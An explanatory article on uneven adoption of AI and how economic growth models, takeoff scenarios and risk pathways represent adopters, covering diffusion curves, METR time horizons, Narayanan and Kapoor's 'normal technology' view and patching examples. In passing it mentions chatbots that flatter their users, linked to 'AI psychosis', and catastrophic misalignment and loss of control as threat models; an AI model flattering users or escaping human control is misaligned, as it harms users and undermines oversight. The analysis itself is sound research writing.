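# Uneven adoption of advanced AI and its consequences for risk models

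## What it means for AI adoption to be uneven

Adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is uneven when some people, organizations or countries use AI systems earlier than others, for more of their work, or in more capable versions. Most important technologies have spread this way. Telephones and electric motors reached some places decades before others, and economists have studied the pattern since the 1950s. Researchers and governments worry that advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a loss of human control over AI systems. Uneven adoption also matters for this reason, because the likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on what AI can do and partly on who is and isn't yet using it.

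### Access, adoption and depth of use

Three hospitals could differ widely in how they use AI. In the first, nobody can use an AI system because the internet connection drops several times a day and there is no money for subscriptions. In the second, a few doctors occasionally ask a chatbot to shorten a letter. In the third, the security team runs AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents read the network logs through the night, look for vulnerabilities in the hospital's own software and draft fixes for the staff to approve. Counting "users" would put the second and third hospitals in the same category, but they would differ as targets for a criminal gang looking for a hospital to extort, because a chatbot that shortens letters does nothing for the network's defences.

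Access means being able to use an AI system, and adoption means actually using it. Depth of use is how much of their work people or organizations do with AI, and how capable the models are. The hospital with the bad connection lacks access. The other two have both adopted AI but differ in depth of use. If the doctors who use AI to write letters lost interest and stopped, their hospital would still have access but would no longer be an adopter.

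The two components of depth can vary independently. An office may run nearly all its paperwork through a cheap old model, while a researcher asks one hard question a week of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. Access also comes in degrees, partly because developers control it. In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected users, usually because others could misuse it. A developer can also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it can't revoke that access later. In internal deployment, a developer uses its models inside the company before anyone outside sees them.

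All this makes figures on AI use hard to interpret. Until the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods and services. It then broadened the question to use in any business function, so the answers from before and after the change do not form one series. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which describes that change, tries instead to measure how deeply companies have adopted AI. It uses a language model to score large American companies from 1 to 5, based on the paragraphs that mention AI in the annual reports they file with the securities regulator. A company gets a 1 if there is no evidence of current use, even if its report discusses AI as a future risk. It gets a 3 for building AI into particular products or processes, and a 5 if AI is central to its strategy and used throughout its operations. The law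 forbids materially false statements in these filings, which should limit exaggeration. But the scores reflect only what companies choose to write about, and a firm whose security team relies on AI agents has no obvious reason to tell its shareholders.

Usage records avoid that problem, but they can miss the use of other products. For *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces, to job titles and to the kind of task in each message. This let them compare how heavily different employees of the same firm used the product. But their comparison counts a company without such an account as a non-adopter, and they acknowledge that it may be using a competitor's product. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cautions more generally that a firm's use of AI tools in some department is not evidence that agents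 run its operations.

### How technologies spread

Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. The share of adopters usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Adoption can level off below 100 percent. In an example from *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), electric motors supplied about 4 percent of factory horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898, gained steadily until about 1940 and levelled off near 90 percent, presumably because other motors suited some specialized jobs better. The pace of adoption also varies widely. The clothes washer took over forty years to spread from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than ten.

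One explanation for the S-shaped curve is that potential adopters expect different benefits from the technology. Most expect a moderate benefit, and the price falls over time. At first, only the few who expect a large benefit buy it. Adoption speeds up as the price falls to what most people will pay, then slows when only those who expect little benefit remain. The other explanation is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so adoption spreads like an infection. If F is the share of adopters and K is the ceiling, the rate of new adoption is bF(1 − F/K), where b measures how readily adoption spreads from person to person. The rate is low when few people have the technology to show others, and low again when few remain to convince. Solving the equation gives the logistic curve, F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))), where m is the date at which adoption reaches half its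 ceiling.

Differences among people and their influence on one another can shape adoption at the same time. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2007) analyzed models in which people differ and also learn from or imitate one another, and found that each type of model produces a characteristic pattern of acceleration in the adoption curve.

An average over the whole population hides which groups are ahead and which are behind. Suppose two groups of equal size follow the same logistic curve towards 100 percent adoption. Each takes ten years to go from 10 percent to 90, but one starts five years after the other. When the average reaches 50 percent, the early group is at 75 percent and the late group is at 25. Someone who knew only the average might assume that half the organizations of every kind had the technology. The gap in adoption rates is also a poor measure of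 the delay between the groups. When the early group has just reached 10 percent, the gap is only about nine points, although the late group is already five years behind.

Adoption lag is the time between a capability's first use anywhere and its use by a given group. In the example, the lag stays constant and the gap eventually closes, but differences in how much countries use a technology can persist after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*. When the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the countries' curves look much alike, except that some sit further to the right because telephones arrived later, and some sit lower because the country used them less once they had arrived. Across the technologies,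 the average lag was 42 years. The lags of poor countries have moved closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. Nobody knows yet whether AI will follow the same course, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that differences in adoption end once a technology has arrived.

An adoption lag that would be negligible in economic history can matter a great deal when a technology improves quickly, which is a serious complication for AI. In the model that Comin and Mestieri use, better versions of a technology keep appearing, and a country with a lag of D years works with the best version from D years ago. If versions improve at a rate γ, the frontier version is better than the country's own by a factor of e^(γD). If the technology's productivity doubles every ten years, a country two years behind uses a version about 13 percent less productive than the leader's.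 If productivity doubles every year, the same lag leaves the country with a version only a quarter as productive.

### Why some adopt late

At any given moment, Hall points out, the choice is between adopting now and deciding later. Much of the cost comes at the start and is gone for good, while the benefits arrive gradually and are uncertain. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, and some laggards are behaving quite sensibly. In the case of AI, the main causes of delay are these:

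- Cost: the purchase price can be the small part, and Hall reports an estimate that adopting a networked computer system costs about ten times as much as the hardware.
- Skills: people have to learn what a system is good for, and OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the Age of AI* (2026) lists skills gaps among the things that hold small firms back, along with lack of time.
- Data: AI needs usable records to work on, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) names data quality and availability as the commonest barriers in government.
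- Regulation: organizations hesitate where the rules are strict or merely unclear, and small firms in OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* had concerns about copyright and other legal questions.
- Liability: a hospital has to answer for a wrong dose even if a machine suggested it, so it has reason to wait until errors are rare.
- Reorganizing work: electric power took some forty years to spread through American factories, in part because owners had to redesign the building and reassign the tasks.
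- Language: models do worse in languages with little digital text, and nearly half of the world's web addresses are in English, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*.
- Electricity and connectivity: some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, by the count in the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

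Cheaper subscriptions and better cables would address only some of these causes, which is why the World Bank expects access to spread faster than meaningful adoption. Different causes also affect different users, such as liability for a hospital in a rich country and power cuts for a clinic in a poor one. An extortion gang needs skills and electricity too, but it has no regulator and worries little about lawsuits.

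### Threat models and takeoff scenarios

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which means. The term comes from computer security, where there is normally an adversary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathways" because some AI disasters would have no clear attacker. Writers on AI safety still use "threat model", and the term usually covers those cases as well.

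Chin applies the idea to catastrophic risks, which involve harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Analysts fill in the steps between these to estimate the probability of the whole chain and to find places to break it. For example, testing a model before its release can help address the hazard, and stockpiling vaccines can limit the consequence.

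Adoption matters because a hazard leads to an event only if somebody uses the model. In one possible threat model for the hospitals, a gang gets hold of a capable model, uses it to find an unknown hole in the software that hospitals run, breaks in and locks the patient records. The attack requires a gang that has learned to use AI well, and it fails if the hospital's own AI agents found the hole a week earlier.

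Takeoff scenarios are broader in scope. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability, and a scenario describes in order how that might happen, including which systems exist at each stage, who runs them and how everyone else responds. A takeoff of months or less is generally considered fast and one of many years slow, though usage varies. (In marketing research, "take-off" instead means the point at which a product's diffusion curve turns sharply upwards.) Governments and AI companies can use the scenarios to work out how much warning they would have and what they would need to prepare in advance.

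The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They therefore see no need to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people remain in control of it. They argue in part that adoption affects how the technology develops. In slides on the essay, Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

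### Whose adoption matters

Four groups' adoption of AI matters disproportionately for catastrophic risk, whereas economists who study productivity have reason to care about every firm. AI developers have the most capable models first and can use them to build the next ones. Would-be attackers include criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and the average attacker's use of AI matters little because one competent group may be enough. Defenders include hospitals, banks, power companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The least prepared defenders can matter most, because one neglected supplier may let an intruder into many other networks. Overseers include regulators, auditors and the employees of AI companies who check the systems. These groups overlap. For example, a government may attack, defend and oversee through separate agencies, each with its own adoption lag.

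People disagree about how risk depends on who adopts AI first and by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption limits risk, because capabilities change the world only as people use them, and institutions can adapt in the meantime. Others think that AI companies' own use matters most, since a company could speed up its research with its own models while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, sees the danger in defenders and governments falling so far behind that a state can no longer respond to the threats that AI creates. Still others see wide adoption itself as the danger, because a society that hands enough of its decisions to AI systems may lose the ability to correct them.

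## How risk models and takeoff scenarios represent adoption

Each of these views depends on who has adopted AI at a given moment, yet most formal models of AI's effects don't represent adopters separately. In some, AI takes over a task as soon as it is able to do it. In others, one average rate of use covers the whole economy. This is only roughly an assumption of uniform deployment, because the modellers have mostly left out the people and organizations that would deploy AI. Leaving them out is a sensible simplification in a forecast of growth, but it causes problems when someone uses the same forecast to think about catastrophe.

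### When ability counts as use

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The paper's simulation is driven by effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. At each step, the simulation converts effective compute into a share of tasks, reassigns those tasks from people to AI, and calculates how much faster the economy and AI research then grow. Faster growth funds more compute for the next step. The median run took about three years to cross the gap and reached full automation in 2043, though Davidson would now give an earlier date.

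Davidson's simulation uses the share of tasks that AI could readily automate in place of actual adoption. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adjust their systems and working habits, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. This definition allows for a small delay, but the simulation doesn't model organizations making those adjustments. Investment also depends on this share. Once it reaches about 6 percent, the whole world "wakes up" to AI's value at the same time and spending accelerates, an assumption that Davidson calls hacky.

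Davidson's model assumes that research on chips and software is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might already do 40 percent of the tasks in such research when it can do 20 percent of tasks overall. This difference reflects only technical difficulty, so the model would treat two companies with different habits, or a hospital and a gang, in the same way.

Davidson warned that leaving out the deployment lag made the simulated growth rates too high. In the median run, the world economy is doubling every 0.7 years a year before full automation. Davidson's own forecast made takeoff about 30 percent longer, partly to allow for slow deployment and the time people need to change jobs. It is debatable, though, whether accounting for the lag should lengthen takeoff. If early systems take years to deploy, they contribute less to building their successors, and progress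 slows. But the effects of several generations may arrive close together if organizations struggle more with weak systems than with strong ones.

This led Davidson to distinguish a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Because of deployment lags, Davidson expected the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than in the simulation, and possibly negative. A government that relied on a visible economic boom for warning could therefore get it too late. The simulated output figures would not reveal this problem, because AI's ability and impact move together in the simulation.

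Davidson did not expect long lags inside AI research, which has no customers to win over and fewer regulations. Later evidence supports that judgement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson then estimated, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), that the speed-up from extra research labour was already roughly twofold.

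The research group Epoch AI built a fuller economic model, *GATE* (2025). Its closest variable to adoption is f(t), the fraction of tasks automated at time t. The model orders tasks from easy to hard on a scale from 0 to 1. Humans and "digital workers" both contribute to tasks below f(t), and only humans contribute to tasks above it. The number of digital workers on a task equals the computing power allotted to it divided by the computing power one digital worker needs. This number, which varies by task, is a crude measure of depth of use.

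In Epoch AI's model, adoption doesn't vary between organizations because the model doesn't represent individual organizations. A single planner allocates all compute, labour and investment to maximize the welfare of one representative household, and never leaves a useful system idle because of untrained staff or legal concerns. The model does include other frictions, which can slow the whole economy at once: expanding factories and data centres quickly costs extra, displaced workers may be unable to move to other tasks, and, in an optional setting, investors are unsure what more compute will achieve.

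*GATE* assumes that every automated task runs on frontier models, even where an older model would be cheaper. Epoch AI expects this simplification to make very little difference to the results, which is plausible for total output. It could matter more in a risk model, because the outcome of a criminal gang's attack on a hospital may depend mostly on the difference between the gang's AI model and the hospital's.

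### Adoption as an average

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, keep ability and use apart. Their m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Their d, the diffusion share, is the fraction of those tasks' instances that people actually perform with AI, where an instance is a single performance, such as one contract review. The gain on each such instance is a, measured in logarithms. To a first approximation, the rise in productivity is

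0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle of their three scenarios for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of the instances, and a is 0.45. The product is about 0.032, or 3 percent.

The diffusion share follows a logistic curve from 0.10 in mid-2026 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in 2030, depending on the scenario. The starting value is partly a judgement. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower value because a firm that has adopted AI still uses it for few tasks, and only some of the time.

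The values for 2030 are assumptions, and people's expectations vary about as widely as the scenarios do. In the team's survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do by then, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 22 to 61 percent. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.6 in the middle scenario, with its other values unchanged, increases the productivity gain from 1.6 percent to 4.9 percent. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly the technology is spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

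This economic model includes an adoption lag, but the lag applies to tasks rather than firms. A diffusion share of 0.4 could mean that every law firm uses AI to review two in five of its contracts, or that two fifths of firms use it for every contract and the rest for none. The model produces the same output in both cases, even though in the second case most firms have no experience with AI.

A more serious problem for risk analysis is that m and d only appear multiplied together. AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work whether it affects 20 percent of tasks and is used on 60 percent of their instances, or affects 60 percent of tasks and is used on 20 percent. If the gain per instance is the same, the two cases are equally productive. But in the second, a determined user could apply AI to three times as much of the economy's range of tasks, and this difference would be invisible in the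 average. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek remarked that AI which can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. That is true of the economy, but a single group of users might be enough to cause an engineered epidemic.

The model also averages AI companies together with the rest of the economy. It assigns research a fixed share of output, so AI raises research spending and GDP by the same percentage. In the most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. A company that ran its own research almost entirely on AI while its customers were still experimenting could not be seen in these figures. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate for innovation is probably a lower bound. They also say that they leave out catastrophic risk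 and may add differences in firms' capacity to adopt AI, so a reader who treated their scenarios as a risk assessment would be misreading them.

### Attackers and developers as separate actors

Published models of misuse usually include an actor, often just one. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, single-agent and linear, with a malicious person, a capable model and a direct path to harm. Chin treats this person's adoption of the model as a given. The classification describes every risk along seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. None covers how many such people there are, how long they need to learn to use the model, or how far defenders have progressed by then. An analyst could add these factors to a pathway as further sources of risk. Without them, the pathway can show how an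 attack might work but not whether attacks become more likely as AI spreads.

The number of actors can matter a great deal. Suppose that each of n groups has an independent chance p of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, ten groups give about 10 percent and a hundred groups give 63 percent. The average person's use of AI would barely register the ninety new groups. (Real groups would not be independent, since they would use similar models and run into the same defences, so the numbers only illustrate the effect.)

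Differences among developers have had more attention. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is part of an older project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, whose members drew a map of linked hypotheses about advanced AI. One node on the map is whether human-level AI will be "distributed" over many comparably powerful systems or concentrated in a few. A sudden jump in capabilities favours concentration, because one AI project presumably makes the jump first. High fixed costs also favour concentration, because they keep competitors out. If AI systems can easily trade pieces of code and knowledge, the leader's advantage spreads to the others.

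The map represents users less carefully. It includes the assumption that economic growth becomes roughly hyperbolic if capabilities explode, which again treats capability as equivalent to use. The narrative scenario *AI 2027* also distinguishes a leading company from everyone else. Comin and Mestieri's model of economic history gives each country its own adoption lag for each technology, so uneven adoption can be modelled mathematically. Few models, however, give attackers, defenders and overseers separate lags and then calculate the resulting risk.

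### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Whether an average is good enough depends on how individual contributions combine into a result. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer named the main possibilities. If the result is a sum, each unit of effort counts the same, whoever supplies it. In a weakest-link case, the lowest contribution determines the result. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of dike along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In a best-shot case, the highest contribution determines the result, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. For contributions x₁ to xₙ, the results are x₁ + … + xₙ, min(x₁, …, xₙ) and max(x₁, …, xₙ).

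Economic output is roughly the sum of what individual firms produce. If one firm is slow to adopt AI, the economy usually loses little more than the gain that firm would have made. The growth models above can therefore reasonably use average adoption to forecast growth.

They even contain a milder form of the weakest link, though it applies to tasks. *GATE* combines the amounts Tᵢ of the various tasks into a total

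T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

If ρ were 1, this would be a plain sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the total approaches the amount of the scarcest task. Suppose ρ is −1, which corresponds to the value Korinek and colleagues use, and there is one unit of every task. If AI then makes half the tasks unlimited and workers stay where they are, the total only doubles, because it is limited by the other half. Economists can therefore model bottlenecks between kinds of work, but a risk model would also need to include bottlenecks between kinds of people.

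The threat of a catastrophic attack depends mostly on the most capable attacker (nearly a "best-shot" case), while the security of a network that connects many organizations depends mostly on its weakest defender (nearly a "weakest-link" case). The relevant comparison is therefore between the best attacker and the worst defender, and either can be very far from the average.

Some defences depend on the most capable defender rather than the weakest link. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot problem of this kind, because one well-equipped team can find it and write a fix for everyone. Each organization still has to install the fix itself, so advanced defenders can do a lot for the laggards, but only up to the point where the laggards have to act. Similarly, one laboratory can develop a vaccine, but the vaccine protects a population only if enough people take it. In ordinary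 crime, such as a gang extorting its victims one at a time, the harm adds up across victims, and a single unprepared clinic adds one more case.

### Two patching schedules with the same average

An invented example shows how an average can mislead in both directions. The maker of a widely used program publishes a fix for a flaw on day 0. In an even world, every organization installs the fix on day 10. In an uneven world, 90 percent install it on day 3, perhaps because AI agents do it for them, and the other 10 percent install it on day 73. The average is 10 days in both worlds, since 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 73 = 10. Once attackers produce an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, any organization without the fix is exposed.

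| | Even world | Uneven world |
|---|---|---|
| Average day of patching | 10 | 10 |
| Share exposed if the exploit arrives on day 14 | 0% | 10% |
| Later exposure per organization, in that case | 0 days | 5.9 days |
| Share exposed if the exploit arrives on day 5 | 100% | 10% |
| Later exposure per organization, in that case | 5 days | 6.8 days |

The even world is clearly safer if the exploit appears on day 14, but if it appears on day 5, which world is safer depends on how the attack works. A worm that reaches every vulnerable machine within an hour would hit everyone in the even world and a tenth of organizations in the uneven one. A gang that breaks into its victims one by one benefits from every day that a target stays vulnerable, so it would do more damage in the uneven world, where organizations are exposed for an average of 6.8 days, against 5 in the even world. If breaking into any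 one organization gives access to all the others, the danger lasts until the last organization patches, which in the uneven world is day 73.

Spreading patch dates out around the same average never reduces total exposure. Once an organization has patched before the exploit arrives, patching even earlier doesn't reduce its exposure, but each day it is late adds a day of exposure. (If T is the day of patching and e the day of the exploit, exposure is max(0, T − e), a convex function of T.) Total exposure is the same in both worlds if the exploit arrives by day 3, and higher in the uneven world if it arrives between day 3 and day 73. Unevenness also moves the last patch later than the average. The argument for unevenness depends on many organizations being protected early.

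Early protection can be worth more than the table shows, because a worm needs vulnerable machines to spread. Suppose each infected machine would infect eight others if none were protected. If 90 percent of machines have the fix, each infected machine infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. In the even world on day 5, nothing stops the outbreak. This assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, which a human attacker wouldn't do.

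Suppose attackers also adopt AI and produce the exploit on day 5 instead of day 14. The share of organizations exposed when it arrives then rises from 0 to 100 percent in the even world but stays at 10 percent in the uneven one. A society with many fast adopters may therefore cope better with a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities than one in which everyone moves at the old average pace. The harm still depends on which organizations are slow, since leaving 10 percent of power companies exposed could cause an emergency, while the same share of dental practices would be a nuisance.

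### How far behind a lag leaves a group

The patching example measures lags in days, but a group that is behind may also be using weaker AI. The formula for countries that adopt late covers this case too. With a lag of L months, the frontier is ahead by a factor of e^(γL), where γ is the rate of improvement. If capability doubles every D months, γ is ln 2 / D, and the gap becomes

2^(L/D).

The best-known measure to put into the formula is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. A lag of 12 months then gives a gap of 2^(12/3.6), or about tenfold. The best public models reach up to 27 hours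 on the newest tasks, so a group a year behind would be using models that reach a little under three hours.

The gap grows when progress speeds up, even if no group adopts more slowly. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. A one-year lag amounts to a factor of about 3.6 at that rate, but a factor of ten at the current rate. A hospital that has always upgraded a year after the leaders could therefore end up in a much worse position without changing anything.

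The factor of ten is more robust than the time horizons behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change the ratio between them. If the 10 percent margin also holds for the 3.6-month figure, a year's lag corresponds to a factor of between 8 and 13.

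But this gap is in the length of tasks, and someone whose model can handle tasks ten times as long doesn't do ten times the damage or mount a defence ten times as good. The gap matters when a particular job falls between the two horizons. If breaking into a certain system takes two hours of skilled work, the leader and the laggard can probably both do it, and if it takes two thousand, probably neither can. At twenty hours, the leader might be able to do it when the laggard can't. Even then, a horizon marks the length at which the model fails half the time, so an attacker who can try again after a failure gets more out of the same model than a defender who has to be right the first time.

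The tasks are also unlike most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task would take a newcomer with little background two hours. An administrator who has run a hospital's network for years may need far less time, and may know things that no model has access to. People can also split a long job into pieces that an older model can manage. The formula also omits money, staff, computing power and legal authority, which all affect what a group can do.

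Late adopters don't always use old models. A clinic that first subscribes next year will get next year's model, but it will lack experience, suitable records and working habits that make use of the system. Representing late adopters as users of older models fits groups that can't get the newest ones, for example because a developer has restricted their release, or that keep an old version because replacing it would mean testing everything again.

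## The view that slow adoption holds risk back

Slow adoption can also be reassuring, because if a new capability takes decades to reach the places where it could do great harm, people have decades to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor made the most influential case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

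### Speed limits at every step

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into the world into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, and using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation. A law firm that decides to use the tool adopts it, and diffusion is the wider process by which law firms take it up en masse. Narayanan's slides on the essay split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and match each step with its own yardstick and obstacles:

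| Step | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
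| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' work consists mostly of other tasks. The steps also affect one another, because developers learn from real use what to fix. The program AlphaZero mastered board games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how much each version could drive before developers improved it again.

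Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions are cautious. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Even the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long and mostly hostile reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, agreed that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis.

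### From slow diffusion to lower risk

Slow diffusion doesn't by itself make anyone safer. The inference needs at least four premises:

1. AI does harm when somebody deploys it, not when a developer builds it.
2. Deployment is slow, especially where errors are costly.
3. Meanwhile, people and organizations keep control of the systems they use.
4. Institutions use the time to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and adapt to it.

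If all four hold, catastrophic risk can stay manageable even while the models improve quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) draws roughly this conclusion. It argues that the path from a capability to its effects on society is long, so there are many points at which to intervene, and the speed of development matters less.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to include auditing a system before deployment and monitoring that alerts a person when it behaves unexpectedly, as well as having a person approve every action. They expect this kind of work to make up a growing part of people's jobs. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Of the risks they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an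 AI system disastrously pursues the wrong goals, the most speculative.

The argument from slow diffusion is much weaker for deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on it there. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they explain that they expect gradual effects on jobs because diffusion is slow. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how resilient society is. They note that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption.

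Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that looks for software flaws by feeding a system unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They still became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the steps that remain after an attacker has the information, such as buying materials and gaining hands-on skill. Better screening of synthetic biology orders would obstruct those steps whether or not the attacker had used AI.

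Proponents of this view prefer building resilience to keeping dangerous models out of circulation, which they think gains a few months at most. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If restrictions are the main defence and then fail, the shock is more sudden. But building resilience is itself a kind of adoption, and its speed is limited too. Schools, hospitals and small agencies have to take up better defences, and the Knight Institute essay concedes that the US government's record on supporting them is underwhelming. The case for low risk therefore depends on protective uses of AI spreading faster than harmful ones, which a slow average rate of adoption doesn't guarantee.

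### What they have changed since

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, because some readers took "normal" to mean predictable. They wrote that AI's social effects are often unpredictable. Most observers had not foreseen "AI psychosis", one of the harms of chatbots that flatter their users, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialized. They also said they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. They maintained their central thesis and said it would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

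Narayanan's position now includes an exception. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". Its example of a discontinuity that might overturn the framework was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The original 2025 essay had treated self-improvement as something the framework could accommodate, and expected it to be gradual. The two statements could still be compatible if self-improvement does turn out to be gradual.

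Narayanan is "not particularly losing sleep" over the possibility, and argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is plausible, since employers would still have to reorganize around the new systems. The argument is less reassuring about a cyberattack or a loss of control, neither of which requires employers to reorganize first.

### Bottlenecks in software development

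Some of the best evidence for speed limits comes from programming, where the use of AI is most advanced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal data to see when each developer first used three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

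Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many current non-users may have been using AI privately. The two groups had been on similar paths before adoption. As a placebo test, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, or saved bundles of related changes, rose by 180 percent, but the projects they worked on rose by only 50 percent and their releases by 30 percent. Most of the extra code did not become finished software, presumably because people still had to review it, combine it and decide what to ship.

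Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain in which the output of each stage needs human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Consider a single stage that gives equal weight to AI-assisted output X and human effort H (the equal weights are only for illustration):

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

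The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y does too. Doubling X then raises Y by 21 percent, and making X unlimited raises it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers limit output however fast the code arrives.

Consumers may be a further bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

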